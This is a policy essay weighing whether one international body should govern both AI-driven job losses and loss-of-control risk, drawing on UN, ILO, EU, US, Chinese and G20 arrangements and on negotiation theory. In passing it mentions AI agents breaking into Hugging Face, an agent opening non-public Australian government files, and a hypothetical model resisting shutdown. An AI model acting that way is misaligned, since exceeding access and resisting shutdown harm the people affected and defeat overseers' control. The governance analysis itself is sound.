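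A clause like this would raise money for displaced workers only if individual companies earned enormous profits. Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year and the clause takes 20% of any company's profit above $1 trillion, or 1% of that output. A company that earned $3 trillion would pay $400 billion, enough to support a great many displaced workers. But ten companies that earned $900 billion each would pay nothing, despite earning $9 trillion combined. If competition kept AI very cheap, it might replace millions of people without making any developer rich enough to pay, because the gains would go to banks, insurers and their customers.

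The trigger is therefore wrong for job displacement, because Country B could lose half its call-centre jobs years before any firm earned a windfall, or without any firm ever earning one. To cover jobs, the clause would need a much lower threshold and a rule that sent some of the money to places that had lost work. It would also have to include firms that use AI, in addition to those that build it, and very few firms that use AI would volunteer.

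International funds could start paying sooner. The World Internet Conference's experts suggest AI development funds run by the World Bank and regional development banks, along with bonds, private investment in computing centres and debt relief for countries that meet targets for developing their technology. They worry that poor countries can't afford to take part in AI. Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and AI chips often cost 10 to 30 times as much there as in developed countries, relative to local incomes.

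These obstacles are real, but money for computing centres doesn't directly support workers. A computing centre employs few people, and local banks might use it to automate their call centres, though it could also help local businesses grow and hire. The experts' proposed funds might make a country richer on average without helping a 50-year-old who lost her call-centre job, unless the rules reserved part of the money for people like her.

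Joining benefits to safety duties would do more to keep countries in an international regime. Belfield offers chips to countries that accept his safeguards. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO, or a separate organisation, to share safe AI technology widely. Both proposals offer governments something they want in return for following rules they might otherwise resent. A fund for displaced workers could work the same way. Country B has no frontier laboratory and little reason to spend money on an AI regulator, but it might gladly set one up if membership brought $150 million a year for its call-centre workers.

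### What a joint body would do in a year

A body with both mandates could combine parts of all these proposals. It would probably need a statistics office, a team that assesses models and countries, a secretariat able to call urgent meetings, and a fund.

| Task | Closest proposal | What none of the proposals specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Collect employment data from every member each month, by occupation and age | Ramos's registries | Which data to collect, and who pays for it in poor countries |
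| Assess new models before release, working through national regulators | Trager and colleagues, Belfield, Ramos | How to estimate a model's effect on employment |
| Assess a fifth of the member countries, covering both AI safety and support for displaced workers | Trager and colleagues, Ramos | The minimum support that a country must provide |
| Convene states when a threshold is crossed | The Finnish-Norwegian call | Any threshold for jobs, and what ministers could order |
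| Collect contributions and pay countries that have lost work | The Windfall Clause, the World Internet Conference's funds | Who pays, how much, and how to prove that AI caused the loss |

The statistics office's work would be the least controversial and possibly the most useful. Payroll records and government surveys produce different results even in the United States, which has some of the best data in the world. An office that persuaded 50 countries to count the same things in the same way would help every government, including those that rejected the body's other advice.

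The assessors would need separate secrecy rules for dangerous capabilities and for effects on jobs. If they found that a model could help somebody design a virus, they would have to restrict the details to a few trusted people. But they should publish at once any finding that a model could do most of a bookkeeper's work, so that schools, unions and labour ministries could prepare. A company might object to the first kind of finding because it could delay a release, and welcome the second because it would advertise the model.

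The institution would also have to respond faster to safety incidents than to job losses. Suppose a laboratory reports that a model has resisted an attempt to shut it down. The secretariat would have to contact every member within hours, and ministers might need to ask other laboratories to stop similar work the same day. If the statistics office reported in June that call-centre employment had fallen by 12% in six countries, the labour ministers could meet in September, after economists had checked whether a recession was to blame. None of the proposals sets out either procedure in this detail, and all of them leave the members to decide what happens if a government ignores the result.

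The fund would settle its accounts in December. In the earlier call-centre example, A's banks and AI companies gained $500 million, so a 30% levy on that gain would exactly cover B's remaining loss of $150 million.

This calculation assumes that everyone knows how many of the job losses AI caused. In practice, B would blame AI for every lost job, and A would point to a recession or to cheaper call centres in a third country. If the fund's economists attributed only half the loss to AI, B would receive $75 million. The fund could avoid this dispute by paying for any large fall in employment in occupations that AI can do, whatever the cause, but contributors would then be insuring other countries against ordinary recessions. None of the proposals includes a formula, so no finance minister could say what membership would cost.

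The designers would also have to decide whether the fund should stop paying a country that fails its safety assessment. Stopping payments would give governments a strong reason to regulate their laboratories, but B's former call-centre workers could lose their support because their government had neglected an inspection. If payments continued regardless, the workers would keep their support, but the fund would no longer help enforce the safety rules. A compromise would be to keep paying workers directly while withholding money or chips from their government, though this assumes the fund could reach individuals in a country whose government was refusing to cooperate.

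## What do existing bodies and governments already do?

Several institutions already do parts of the work of a joint body with a statistics office, model assessors and a fund, but no such body exists. Two groups of scientists study AI's effects on jobs alongside the risk of losing control of it. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has treaties on dismissal, the UN Security Council can impose sanctions, and the European Union can fine AI companies. But outside Europe, the bodies that study both dangers have no power over either, and the United States opposes giving them any.

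### Two panels of scientists

The UN's current arrangements began with a 39-member advisory body that António Guterres set up in 2023. It published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, with seven recommendations in September 2024, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). The body's members considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. They accepted that states might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. That position was reasonable then, but it is harder to defend now that a swarm of AI agents has broken into another company.

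Two things they did recommend, a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, now exist. The UN General Assembly created both without a vote on 26 August 2025, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't join. The panel publishes one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs when it considers them necessary.

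The panel could estimate how many months a waiting period for new models would gain, but it couldn't advise governments to require one. It could also predict that AI will replace a third of call-centre workers, but it couldn't recommend a benefit for them.

Both dangers fall within the panel's remit. At its first meeting, Guterres called the mandate "intentionally broad", ranging from frontier systems to the effects on societies and economies (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, including economic implications and security, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In the report, the panel warned that by the time policymakers have clear evidence, it may be too late to act on it, a warning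 that applies much more to extinction than to unemployment.

A broad mandate doesn't guarantee equal attention to every issue it covers. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's first brief, on the Hugging Face attack and the risk of losing control. The choice is understandable because scientists had a definite event to explain and world leaders were about to arrive in New York. A slow fall in hiring will never offer such an occasion, so if a joint body is to take jobs seriously, its rules should probably include a separate duty to report on them.

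The other assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio chairs it and co-chairs the UN panel. The 2026 edition classes loss of control as a malfunction of AI systems and labour-market effects as a broader risk to society, and covers them in separate chapters. The report covers only general-purpose AI, while the UN panel can assess any non-military AI. A government that wants scientists to assess both dangers together can therefore already consult two groups, though it probably needs only one.

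### Two days a year to discuss everything

Governments discuss the UN panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets once a year for up to two days. The UN General Assembly set seven topics for it, including safe and trustworthy AI and the technology's social and economic implications, so delegates can discuss both extinction and unemployment. The topics also include human rights, open-source software and the shortage of computing power in poor countries. If each of the UN's 193 members spoke for five minutes, their speeches would take about 16 hours, or two full working days, leaving no time for companies or campaigners.

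The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations. The sessions end with a summary by the two chairs and produce no rules.

The second session, in New York in 2027, could have more influence. Its chairs have to consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. In the session that begins in September 2027, the General Assembly may also use that review to decide whether the panel and dialogue should continue. Supporters of joint regulation could try to get both job losses and existential risk onto the list of priorities. This would take no treaty and little money, but it would give them only a shared list.

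Funding is a weakness of both bodies. UN members asked the Secretary-General to staff them from existing resources and encouraged voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and the private sector. An AI company could therefore help pay for the panel that assesses its products. Contributions must be disclosed publicly, which offers some protection, but a body that could order companies to stop training models would need a safer source of funding.

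### The ILO can criticise but not punish

The ILO has had rules about workers who lose their jobs to new technology since long before language models existed. Its conventions are treaties that bind the countries that ratify them.

The Employment Policy Convention of 1964 requires governments to pursue full, productive and freely chosen employment as a major goal, but not to achieve it. A government that retrained people energetically and still had 15% unemployment would have complied.

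The Termination of Employment Convention of 1982 requires employers to have a valid reason to dismiss anyone. An employer planning dismissals for economic, technological or similar reasons must also inform workers' representatives in good time, give them a chance to discuss alternatives and notify the authorities. Countries may limit these additional duties to dismissals above a certain number.

Suppose the insurance office from the earlier example wants to dismiss 20 claims clerks because AI can do their work. Under the convention, the managers would have to explain the plan and listen to suggestions, such as moving some of the clerks to the complaints department. They could then still dismiss all 20, because the needs of the business count as a valid reason. Like other dismissal rules, the convention wouldn't apply if they just stopped hiring clerks.

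Only about 35 countries have ratified the 1982 convention, including France and Spain but not the United States, China, India, Japan, Germany or Britain.

The ILO supervises its conventions more carefully than most international bodies do. Governments send it regular reports, independent legal experts comment on them, and every June representatives of governments, employers and unions question some of the worst offenders in public. If a government ignores the findings of a formal inquiry, the ILO's annual conference can recommend that other members take action. It first did so in 2000, against Myanmar, over forced labour. But the ILO can't fine a government or order a trade ban, and a country that failed to consult a few thousand redundant clerks could expect only written criticism.

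The ILO's research on AI is more useful at the moment. In 2025 ILO researchers estimated that one in four workers worldwide was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and 3.3% were in the most exposed group. The ILO would be the obvious organisation to host the monthly employment statistics that a joint body would need. It has no mandate to judge whether an AI model might escape from a laboratory, and labour inspectors could offer little help in assessing that risk.

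### The Security Council and the limits of peace and security

If the UN Security Council finds a threat to international peace, it can order every UN member country to impose sanctions, or authorise the use of force. Any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto such a decision.

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Its earlier discussions of AI were more general. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI falls within the Council's purview because it makes dangerous expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders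 to brief UN* described a more direct threat, that interactions between algorithms could start a war.

The invited speakers mostly discussed subjects that fit this argument. Amodei named misuse and loss of control as the two main risks and suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)). Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents, and Bengio added the concentration of power to the list of threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio's addition is the closest to the concern about job losses, because Drago and Laine expect power to become concentrated when the powerful no longer need workers.

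RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported that the meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of AI development.

The UN Security Council stretched its mandate beyond armed conflict in 2014, when it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. If a country lost most of its export jobs to AI and collapsed into a civil war that spread to its neighbours, the Council could certainly act. But sanctions don't help people who have lost their jobs, and peacekeepers would arrive years after wage support might have prevented the war.

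Adding jobs to the Council's agenda would also make its work on AI less focused. Countries raised such varied AI issues in an earlier debate that the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* concluded the Council should refine its focus if it did more on the subject. Ramos was right that the September briefing neglected workers, but the Council is a poor place to correct that because it treats issues as matters of war and peace.

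### Europe regulates both, in different laws

The EU has gone further than anyone else, and it treats the two dangers almost entirely separately.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, names four systemic risks that every signatory has to examine:

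- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Job displacement is not on the list. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and a lawyer might argue that mass unemployment is one, since the legal definition includes harm to "society as a whole". But it would be hard to tell a developer how to reduce that risk except by making its model less useful.

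Elsewhere in the Act, legislators classed AI that employers use to recruit, promote, monitor or dismiss people as "high-risk". Employers must, for example, have people oversee such a system and tell workers about it before using it. These rules are meant to prevent unfair or careless decisions. They would apply to an employer that used AI to choose which ten of its 40 clerks to dismiss, but not to one that dismissed all 40 because AI now did their work, unless it also used AI to make that decision.

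A 1998 EU directive on collective redundancies requires a company planning mass dismissals to consult workers' representatives and notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally can't take effect for 30 days. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers, also run by the EU, helps pay for retraining and job searches when a company lays off at least 200 people. Since 2021, governments have been able to qualify without attributing the layoffs to globalisation or a financial crisis, so large layoffs from automation count too. The fund's administrators therefore don't have to work out how many of the jobs AI destroyed, as those running a worldwide fund limited to AI would.

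The European Commission is already, in a limited sense, a shared institution for both dangers. One of its departments supervises frontier models and another helps people who have lost their jobs. They use different laws and staff, and nobody there has to weigh job losses against a small chance of extinction. This is encouraging for Ramos, but the Commission can rely on a parliament, a court and a common budget, and the UN has nothing comparable. The Commission's power over loss of control also comes mostly from companies' wish to sell in Europe. It would have much less power over a new model that an American developer used only inside its own laboratory, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test rather than on sale.

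### Washington wants no global regulator

The American government has opposed even the weakest form of UN oversight, a scientific panel that can only publish reports. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" and said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence (AP, 2026). A proposal for inspectors would presumably have met even more resistance.

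Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, took the same position at the Security Council. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He said that American legislators would regulate on behalf of Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. In his view, international meetings are for sharing good practice so that each country can build its own expertise.

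For job displacement, this is a respectable position, and Gates would also leave support for workers to national governments.

It works much less well for loss of control. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and opened files that weren't public, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Australia's parliament could pass laws to protect Australians, but it couldn't send an inspector into a laboratory in California. It would have to ask the American government, and an international agreement is roughly a way to arrange that kind of access.

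Washington accepts some cooperation. Before Trump met Xi on 24 September, the two sides discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. They then agreed on a channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as a narrow deal. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking American hospitals, an early warning from Beijing might save lives and keep the Americans from mistaking an accident for an act of war. The channel creates no inspectors or limits, and even mass layoffs wouldn't qualify as an incident.

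### Beijing: job checks at home, global rules abroad

China's position is almost the reverse of the American one. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries should form a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, CNews reported. He also attacked major powers that tried to keep their technological lead through monopoly and said that AI should not become a "rich people's game", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China may want an international body to guarantee access to technology, because it is trying to catch up and can't freely buy the best American chips. Consensus would also let it block any rule it disliked.

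The Chinese government addresses AI job losses through domestic policy. On 23 October the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines with 18 tasks, including warning systems for employment risks and training for workers who have to change occupation (Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026)). Under the guidelines, companies that introduce AI on a large scale should consider an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers and help them retrain or find other jobs. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, reports that the guidelines also call for an assessment of employment risks before an AI project goes ahead if it could significantly affect jobs in a field that companies need official permission to enter.

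Officials can learn more about job losses from assessing projects than from the evaluations of AI systems that Ramos wants. Suppose a delivery company applies to open an automated sorting centre where 3,000 people now work by hand. Its business plan will show how many sorters it expects to keep and when the others will go. Officials can check those figures and ask for a slower timetable. They can also see whether the company intends to stop hiring, which European and ILO rules on dismissal largely do not cover.

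The approach would work less well in offices. An accounting firm can buy 50 subscriptions to an AI assistant without starting a project that anyone would notice.

It is also unclear how strictly officials will apply the guidelines. ABC Color's *China pide cautela al sustituir trabajadores por IA* (2026) notes that they contain no general obligations or deadlines for companies. Local governments are supposed to carry them out according to local conditions, and a mayor who wants investment may use that discretion to favour automation. The government also wants AI to spread, and the guidelines promote new AI-based industries and occupations. Still, among the major AI powers, China has come closest to a routine check on job displacement before it happens, and it did so without an international body.

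Other permanent members of the Council fall between these positions. Russia's deputy ambassador said each country should decide its own controls on AI, while France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted countries to write rules together within the UN (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

### London's shrinking list

Britain came closest to putting job losses and existential risk on one international agenda. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. He recalled that the first industrial revolution brought workers "enormous suffering and exploitation" before things improved (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026)). The next day his foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, listed what the presidency would cover, naming the future of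 jobs first, before protecting children, cybersecurity and biosecurity (the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

By 30 November, Burnham had largely dropped jobs from his proposals. He told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, ready for leaders to agree at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: people should stay in control of AI systems, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public, including in science and medicine. The last could include employment, but it doesn't suggest that workers were a main concern. Work came up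 that day mostly as a benefit of AI. Smout and Piper's *UK PM Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* reported that Burnham planned to tell the committee that AI could "create good jobs".

Sanders's proposals followed the same pattern in 2026, probably for similar reasons. A cyberattack had just forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said the government was treating the attack as AI-enabled. He could describe an international standard for reporting such incidents in a sentence, but one for jobs would have started an argument with 20 other governments about taxes and dismissal law.

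The G20 is a useful place to negotiate because both the United States and China are members. Neither the EU nor the group behind the Finnish-Norwegian call includes both. Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles that each country then implemented itself. Kratsios might accept that approach, since it leaves regulation to national governments. But the G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors or penalties, so the compact will be only as strong as Trump and Xi allow. They would find it easiest to weaken independent assessment of AI companies, which would be the compact's most valuable part.

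Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is due to publish technical standards for other countries to discuss. Negotiators have a year left, so they could still put jobs back into the compact. The easiest addition would be a promise to share employment data, which costs little and commits nobody to a particular policy.

### Soldiers, and other gaps

The most worrying gap is military AI. The General Assembly limited the scientific panel and the dialogue to non-military AI, and the EU excluded systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes from the AI Act. The ILO's dismissal rules weren't designed for the military either.

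This is unfortunate because both dangers could arise there at once. Kulveit and colleagues see a protection in soldiers' ability to refuse orders. A government that replaced its soldiers with AI would remove that protection and also give weapons to systems that might escape its control. The Security Council could discuss this, but its permanent members include the countries most likely to replace their soldiers with AI.

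These bodies don't protect workers whose customers are abroad either. The EU's fund covers only workers in the EU, the ILO has no money to replace lost wages, and the G20's safeguards don't mention these workers. A country that loses its call-centre exports to AI can raise the issue at the Global Dialogue, where it has five minutes to speak.

The table shows how much each international body can do about each danger. "Control" means loss of control and the existential risk that might follow, and a dash means the body currently does nothing of that kind.

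| Body | Scientific assessment | Common standards | Verification | Binding limits with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Both | – | – | – |
| International AI Safety Report | Both | – | – | – |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discusses the panel's findings on both | Can discuss both, adopts none | – | – |
| ILO | Jobs | Jobs | Jobs, mainly from governments' own reports | Binding treaties on jobs, but no penalties |
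| Security Council | Briefings on control | – | – | Possible for control, subject to veto |
| European Union | Both, separately | Control; also hiring software and mass dismissals | Control; national authorities check dismissals | Fines for control; national penalties for unlawful dismissals |
| US–China channel | Notices of serious incidents | – | – | – |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | – | Control | Control, by independent experts | – |

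## Would one institution do better than two?

A government that wants stronger rules on both job losses and loss of control could support one new institution with power over both, or a stronger ILO alongside a separate agency for frontier AI. Ramos prefers one institution because she fears that otherwise no agency will be responsible for some harms. One institution might also win over countries that would reject a safety treaty on its own. But an unpopular jobs policy could prevent agreement on a safety treaty that every country would otherwise have signed, and an institution with two tasks may be slow at the urgent one.

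### What the two tasks could share

In their *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) made an early case for dealing with AI's present harms and future dangers together. Both had helped to collect signatures for a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and critics had complained that it distracted people from harm that was already happening. Brauner and Chan replied that both problems arise because nobody knows how to build AI that reliably does what its designers intend, and because competition pushes organisations to use it without enough checks. One of their examples is the Dutch tax authority, which relied on AI risk profiles when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty.

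They also proposed shared remedies. Governments would monitor large uses of computing power, independent auditors would examine AI laboratories, and an international organisation would write universal standards for national agencies to enforce. An auditor checking a model for racial bias might also discover that it could copy itself.

This reasoning works less well for jobs. The Dutch system hurt people because it made mistakes, but an AI system that replaces a claims clerk hurts her by doing her work properly, so an auditor would have no fault to report. Brauner and Chan mention only in passing that competition encourages replacing workers, and they accept that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

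Some measurements would still serve both purposes. Safety assessors and labour ministries both need to know whether a model can work for a week without supervision, because such a model could do a lot of damage in that time and could probably do somebody's job. Records of who uses computing power, and for what, would help inspectors find secret training runs and would show how quickly employers were adopting AI.

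Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Fragmentation and the Future*, used the history of trade, security and environmental agreements to compare a single AI institution with many separate ones. In an earlier conference paper, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), they pointed out that separate bodies would each have to hire machine-learning experts, who are in high demand, and that poorer countries would struggle to take part in all of them. These are good reasons to have one testing team and one database, but weaker reasons to have one institution, since two agencies can share a testing team.

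### When agencies work against each other

Separate agencies can also undo each other's work. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, so ozone officials were promoting chemicals that made climate change worse. Cihon and colleagues blame the lack of a central authority that could settle such conflicts. Governments did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016.

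Rules on AI could conflict in a similar way. A labour agency might persuade governments to tax the AI services that companies sell to employers. Employers would buy less AI and more clerks would keep their jobs, but the AI companies would have thousands of spare chips. They could use those chips for AI-run research inside their laboratories, which Amodei wants to slow down. The labour agency would then have made everybody less safe, perhaps without realising it. In a single institution, the safety staff would at least have a chance to object first.

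Governments solved the HFC problem by amending the ozone treaty, without merging the ozone and climate bodies, though they were wrong to take 29 years over it. Two AI agencies could each have a duty to consult the other before adopting a rule, which would be much easier to arrange than a merger. A merger wouldn't guarantee good coordination anyway, since even ministries of the same government can fail to coordinate.

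Several agencies also let powerful countries choose the one they like best. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries kept intellectual property away from a UN trade body sympathetic to developing countries and eventually moved it to the World Trade Organization (WTO). With two AI agencies, a government that disliked the strict one could take difficult issues to the other. But changing venue can also help a good proposal succeed. Campaigners against landmines won a ban by leaving a slow forum for a new one, which they could not have done if a single institution had controlled the subject.

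### A bargain that needs both halves

The best argument for joining the two subjects comes from the theory of negotiation. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) defines issue linkage as countries binding themselves to negotiate on two issues jointly instead of on one. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) treats linkage as a form of exchange through which countries can reach more agreements that benefit them all.

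The table shows how this might work for AI. States A and B are the two countries from the call-centre example, except that A now also worries about losing control of its companies' models. The numbers show how much each government thinks it would gain or lose.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety treaty | +5 | −2 |
| Jobs fund | −3 | +6 |
| Both together | +2 | +4 |

B rejects a separate safety treaty because B would have to pay for a regulator and turn away investors who wanted to build a data centre without scrutiny. A rejects a separate jobs fund because A would pay for it. Both governments sign the combined package because both gain from it.

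The package also gives both A and B a reason to keep their word. A would save 3 by stopping its payments into the fund, but it would lose the 5 it gets from the safety treaty if B walked out in response. B would save 2 by neglecting its inspections, but it would lose 6 if A stopped paying.

The second half of the bargain could be about something other than jobs. A could pay B 3 units in cash to sign the safety treaty, leaving A with 2 and B with 1, or offer chips, as Belfield proposes. The fund beats cash here only because B's government values it at twice what it costs A, which could be realistic if B is poor and has thousands of people newly out of work. A's parliament might also find it easier to defend help for unemployed people than a payment to a foreign finance ministry.

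A bigger difficulty is that the countries whose signatures now matter most for safety are not much like B. The United States and China would both expect to pay into a jobs fund, so the fund would give neither of them a reason to sign. China would probably want better access to chips. Linking safety to jobs would become much more useful if training became so cheap that dozens of countries could build a dangerous model, because A would then need B's signature.

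### A bargain that one half ruins

The numbers could easily be different. B might fear runaway AI as much as A does, and the jobs fund might cost more.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety treaty | +3 | +3 |
| Jobs fund | −5 | +4 |
| Both together | −2 | +7 |

Both governments would sign a safety treaty now. But if the only treaty on offer includes the fund, A refuses, and neither country gets the protection both wanted.

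The negotiators could shrink the fund. At 40% of its size it would cost A 2 and give B 1.6, so the package would be worth 1 to A and 4.6 to B. But A would get 3 from the safety treaty alone, so B would have to threaten to reject that treaty unless A paid. B would lose 3 by carrying out the threat, so A may not believe it, and the world would have no safety treaty while they argued. Countries often use linkage this way. Tollison and Willett observed that most of the well-publicised linkage proposals of their day seemed to come from countries trying to extend their bargaining or veto power from one subject to others.

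Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that adding an issue can create or destroy room for an agreement, and can bring unforeseen complications. If every country that negotiators need would gain from a safety treaty by itself, they should therefore leave jobs out of it. Both countries gain from the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September, and it might well not exist if either leader had insisted on a fund for displaced workers.

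Countries can link issues without a shared institution. For example, two treaties, each with its own agency, could come into force on the same day, once both have enough signatures. A single institution whose members must accept both mandates is more rigid. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, use the term "tie-in" for a requirement that agreements cover several subjects. Tie-in makes negotiators link the subjects whether or not it helps, while separate institutions let them link the subjects when one country needs persuading and keep them apart when another would walk out.

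### Tinbergen's rule

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed in the 1950s that a government with several independent targets generally needs at least as many independent instruments. If regulators used only a limit on computing power, they would soon run into this problem. Let c be the percentage by which they cut computing power and w the amount they spend on topping up the wages of displaced workers. In a very simple model:

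safety = c

help for workers = 0.5c + w

Suppose the regulators want 20 units of safety and 30 of help for workers. If they can only cut computing power, a 20% cut gives them enough safety but only 10 units of help for workers. To reach 30 they would have to cut it by 60%, three times as much as safety requires, and hospitals and researchers would lose computing power needlessly. If they can also spend money, they can cut computing power by 20% and provide the other 20 units of help by spending on wages.

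A regulator willing to exceed the safety target could make the 60% cut, so Tinbergen's rule makes using a single instrument wasteful, not impossible. The rule is about instruments and has very little bearing on institutions. Many central banks both set interest rates and supervise commercial banks, using different powers for each. The rule is therefore a strong argument against relying on a computing limit for both dangers, but a weak one against an institution that has both a computing limit and a fund.

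### Who would be in the room, and for how long

The two tasks need different people. At the ILO's annual conference, delegates from unions and employers vote alongside governments, which is sensible because they know what happens in workplaces and will have to live with the rules. A meeting about a model that can design viruses should include as few people as possible. A joint institution could have separate chambers for labour and safety, but its director and budget committee would still have to choose between them. Employment figures come out every month and bad ones anger voters, while preventing an extinction has no visible result, so a director under pressure might slowly move money from safety to jobs. In a year with a serious AI incident, the pressure would be to favour safety.

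Delay is a more serious objection. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while 125 parties took 91 months, from 1986, to agree on a 38% cut. The larger number of countries explains some of the difference, but the later talks also covered services and intellectual property. Negotiations on an AI treaty that lasted 91 months and ended in December 2026 would have started in May 2019, when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2. Rules agreed in the first few years would probably have needed rewriting before anyone could sign them.

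The tariff talks also show why negotiators put up with long agendas. Countries that wanted to sell more farm goods and textiles accepted rules on intellectual property in return, and many of them would have rejected those rules if they had been negotiated separately. The combined talks took longer, but negotiators could accept the delay because nobody expected tariffs to cause a sudden disaster in the meantime.

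If an institution covers job losses because AI causes them, it will find it hard to refuse other subjects. AI also affects copyright, electricity bills and children's friendships, and people campaign about each of these. Governments could prevent this expansion by listing the institution's tasks in its charter and requiring a two-thirds vote to add another. Such lists tend to grow, though, and the UN's Global Dialogue already had seven topics when it started.

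### Many bodies that can break, or one

A single institution concentrates the risk of failure. If every institution has a 30% chance of failing, a joint one would leave both dangers unregulated 30% of the time. Two separate institutions, failing independently, would both fail only 9% of the time. But both would work only 49% of the time, compared with 70% for the joint institution, and just one would work the remaining 42% of the time. Under either arrangement, the safety rules and the jobs rules would each work 70% of the time. Two institutions are therefore better only if having one that works is worth more than half as much as having both. That might be true, because the working institution could lend its experts and data to governments trying to repair the other, but the numbers alone don't favour either arrangement.

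The two institutions might not fail independently. An American withdrawal could cripple both at once. Environmental governance offers some reassurance. It consists of a great many separate agreements, and Morin and Kim (2025) argue in *Too Complex to Fail* that this complexity makes it better than more centralised systems at absorbing shocks such as a withdrawal.

Cihon and colleagues similarly argue that a single institution could be brittle. Companies would have only one institution to lobby, and if it failed publicly, that could discredit later and better proposals. They suggest expiry dates and regular renegotiation as protection. They also warn that a central institution usually has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, left out most legal obligations so that the American president could join without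 the Senate's approval. Adding job losses to existential risk would make this choice harder, because a country might stay out over either subject.

*Fragmentation and the Future* concludes that a well-designed institution "covering a set of coherent issues" could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than having no central institution. The main question is then whether job losses and extinction risk are coherent enough to share one. They are coherent for testers measuring what a model can do, but much less so for officials deciding how to respond.

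Research since 2020 suggests that the choice is less simple than one institution or two. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes many new and partly overlapping arrangements, and an earlier study led by Geith counted more than a hundred institutions with no hierarchy among them. Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected some fragmentation to be inevitable. A joint institution would add to these institutions rather than replace them, so it might reduce the number of gaps Ramos describes but would hardly eliminate them.

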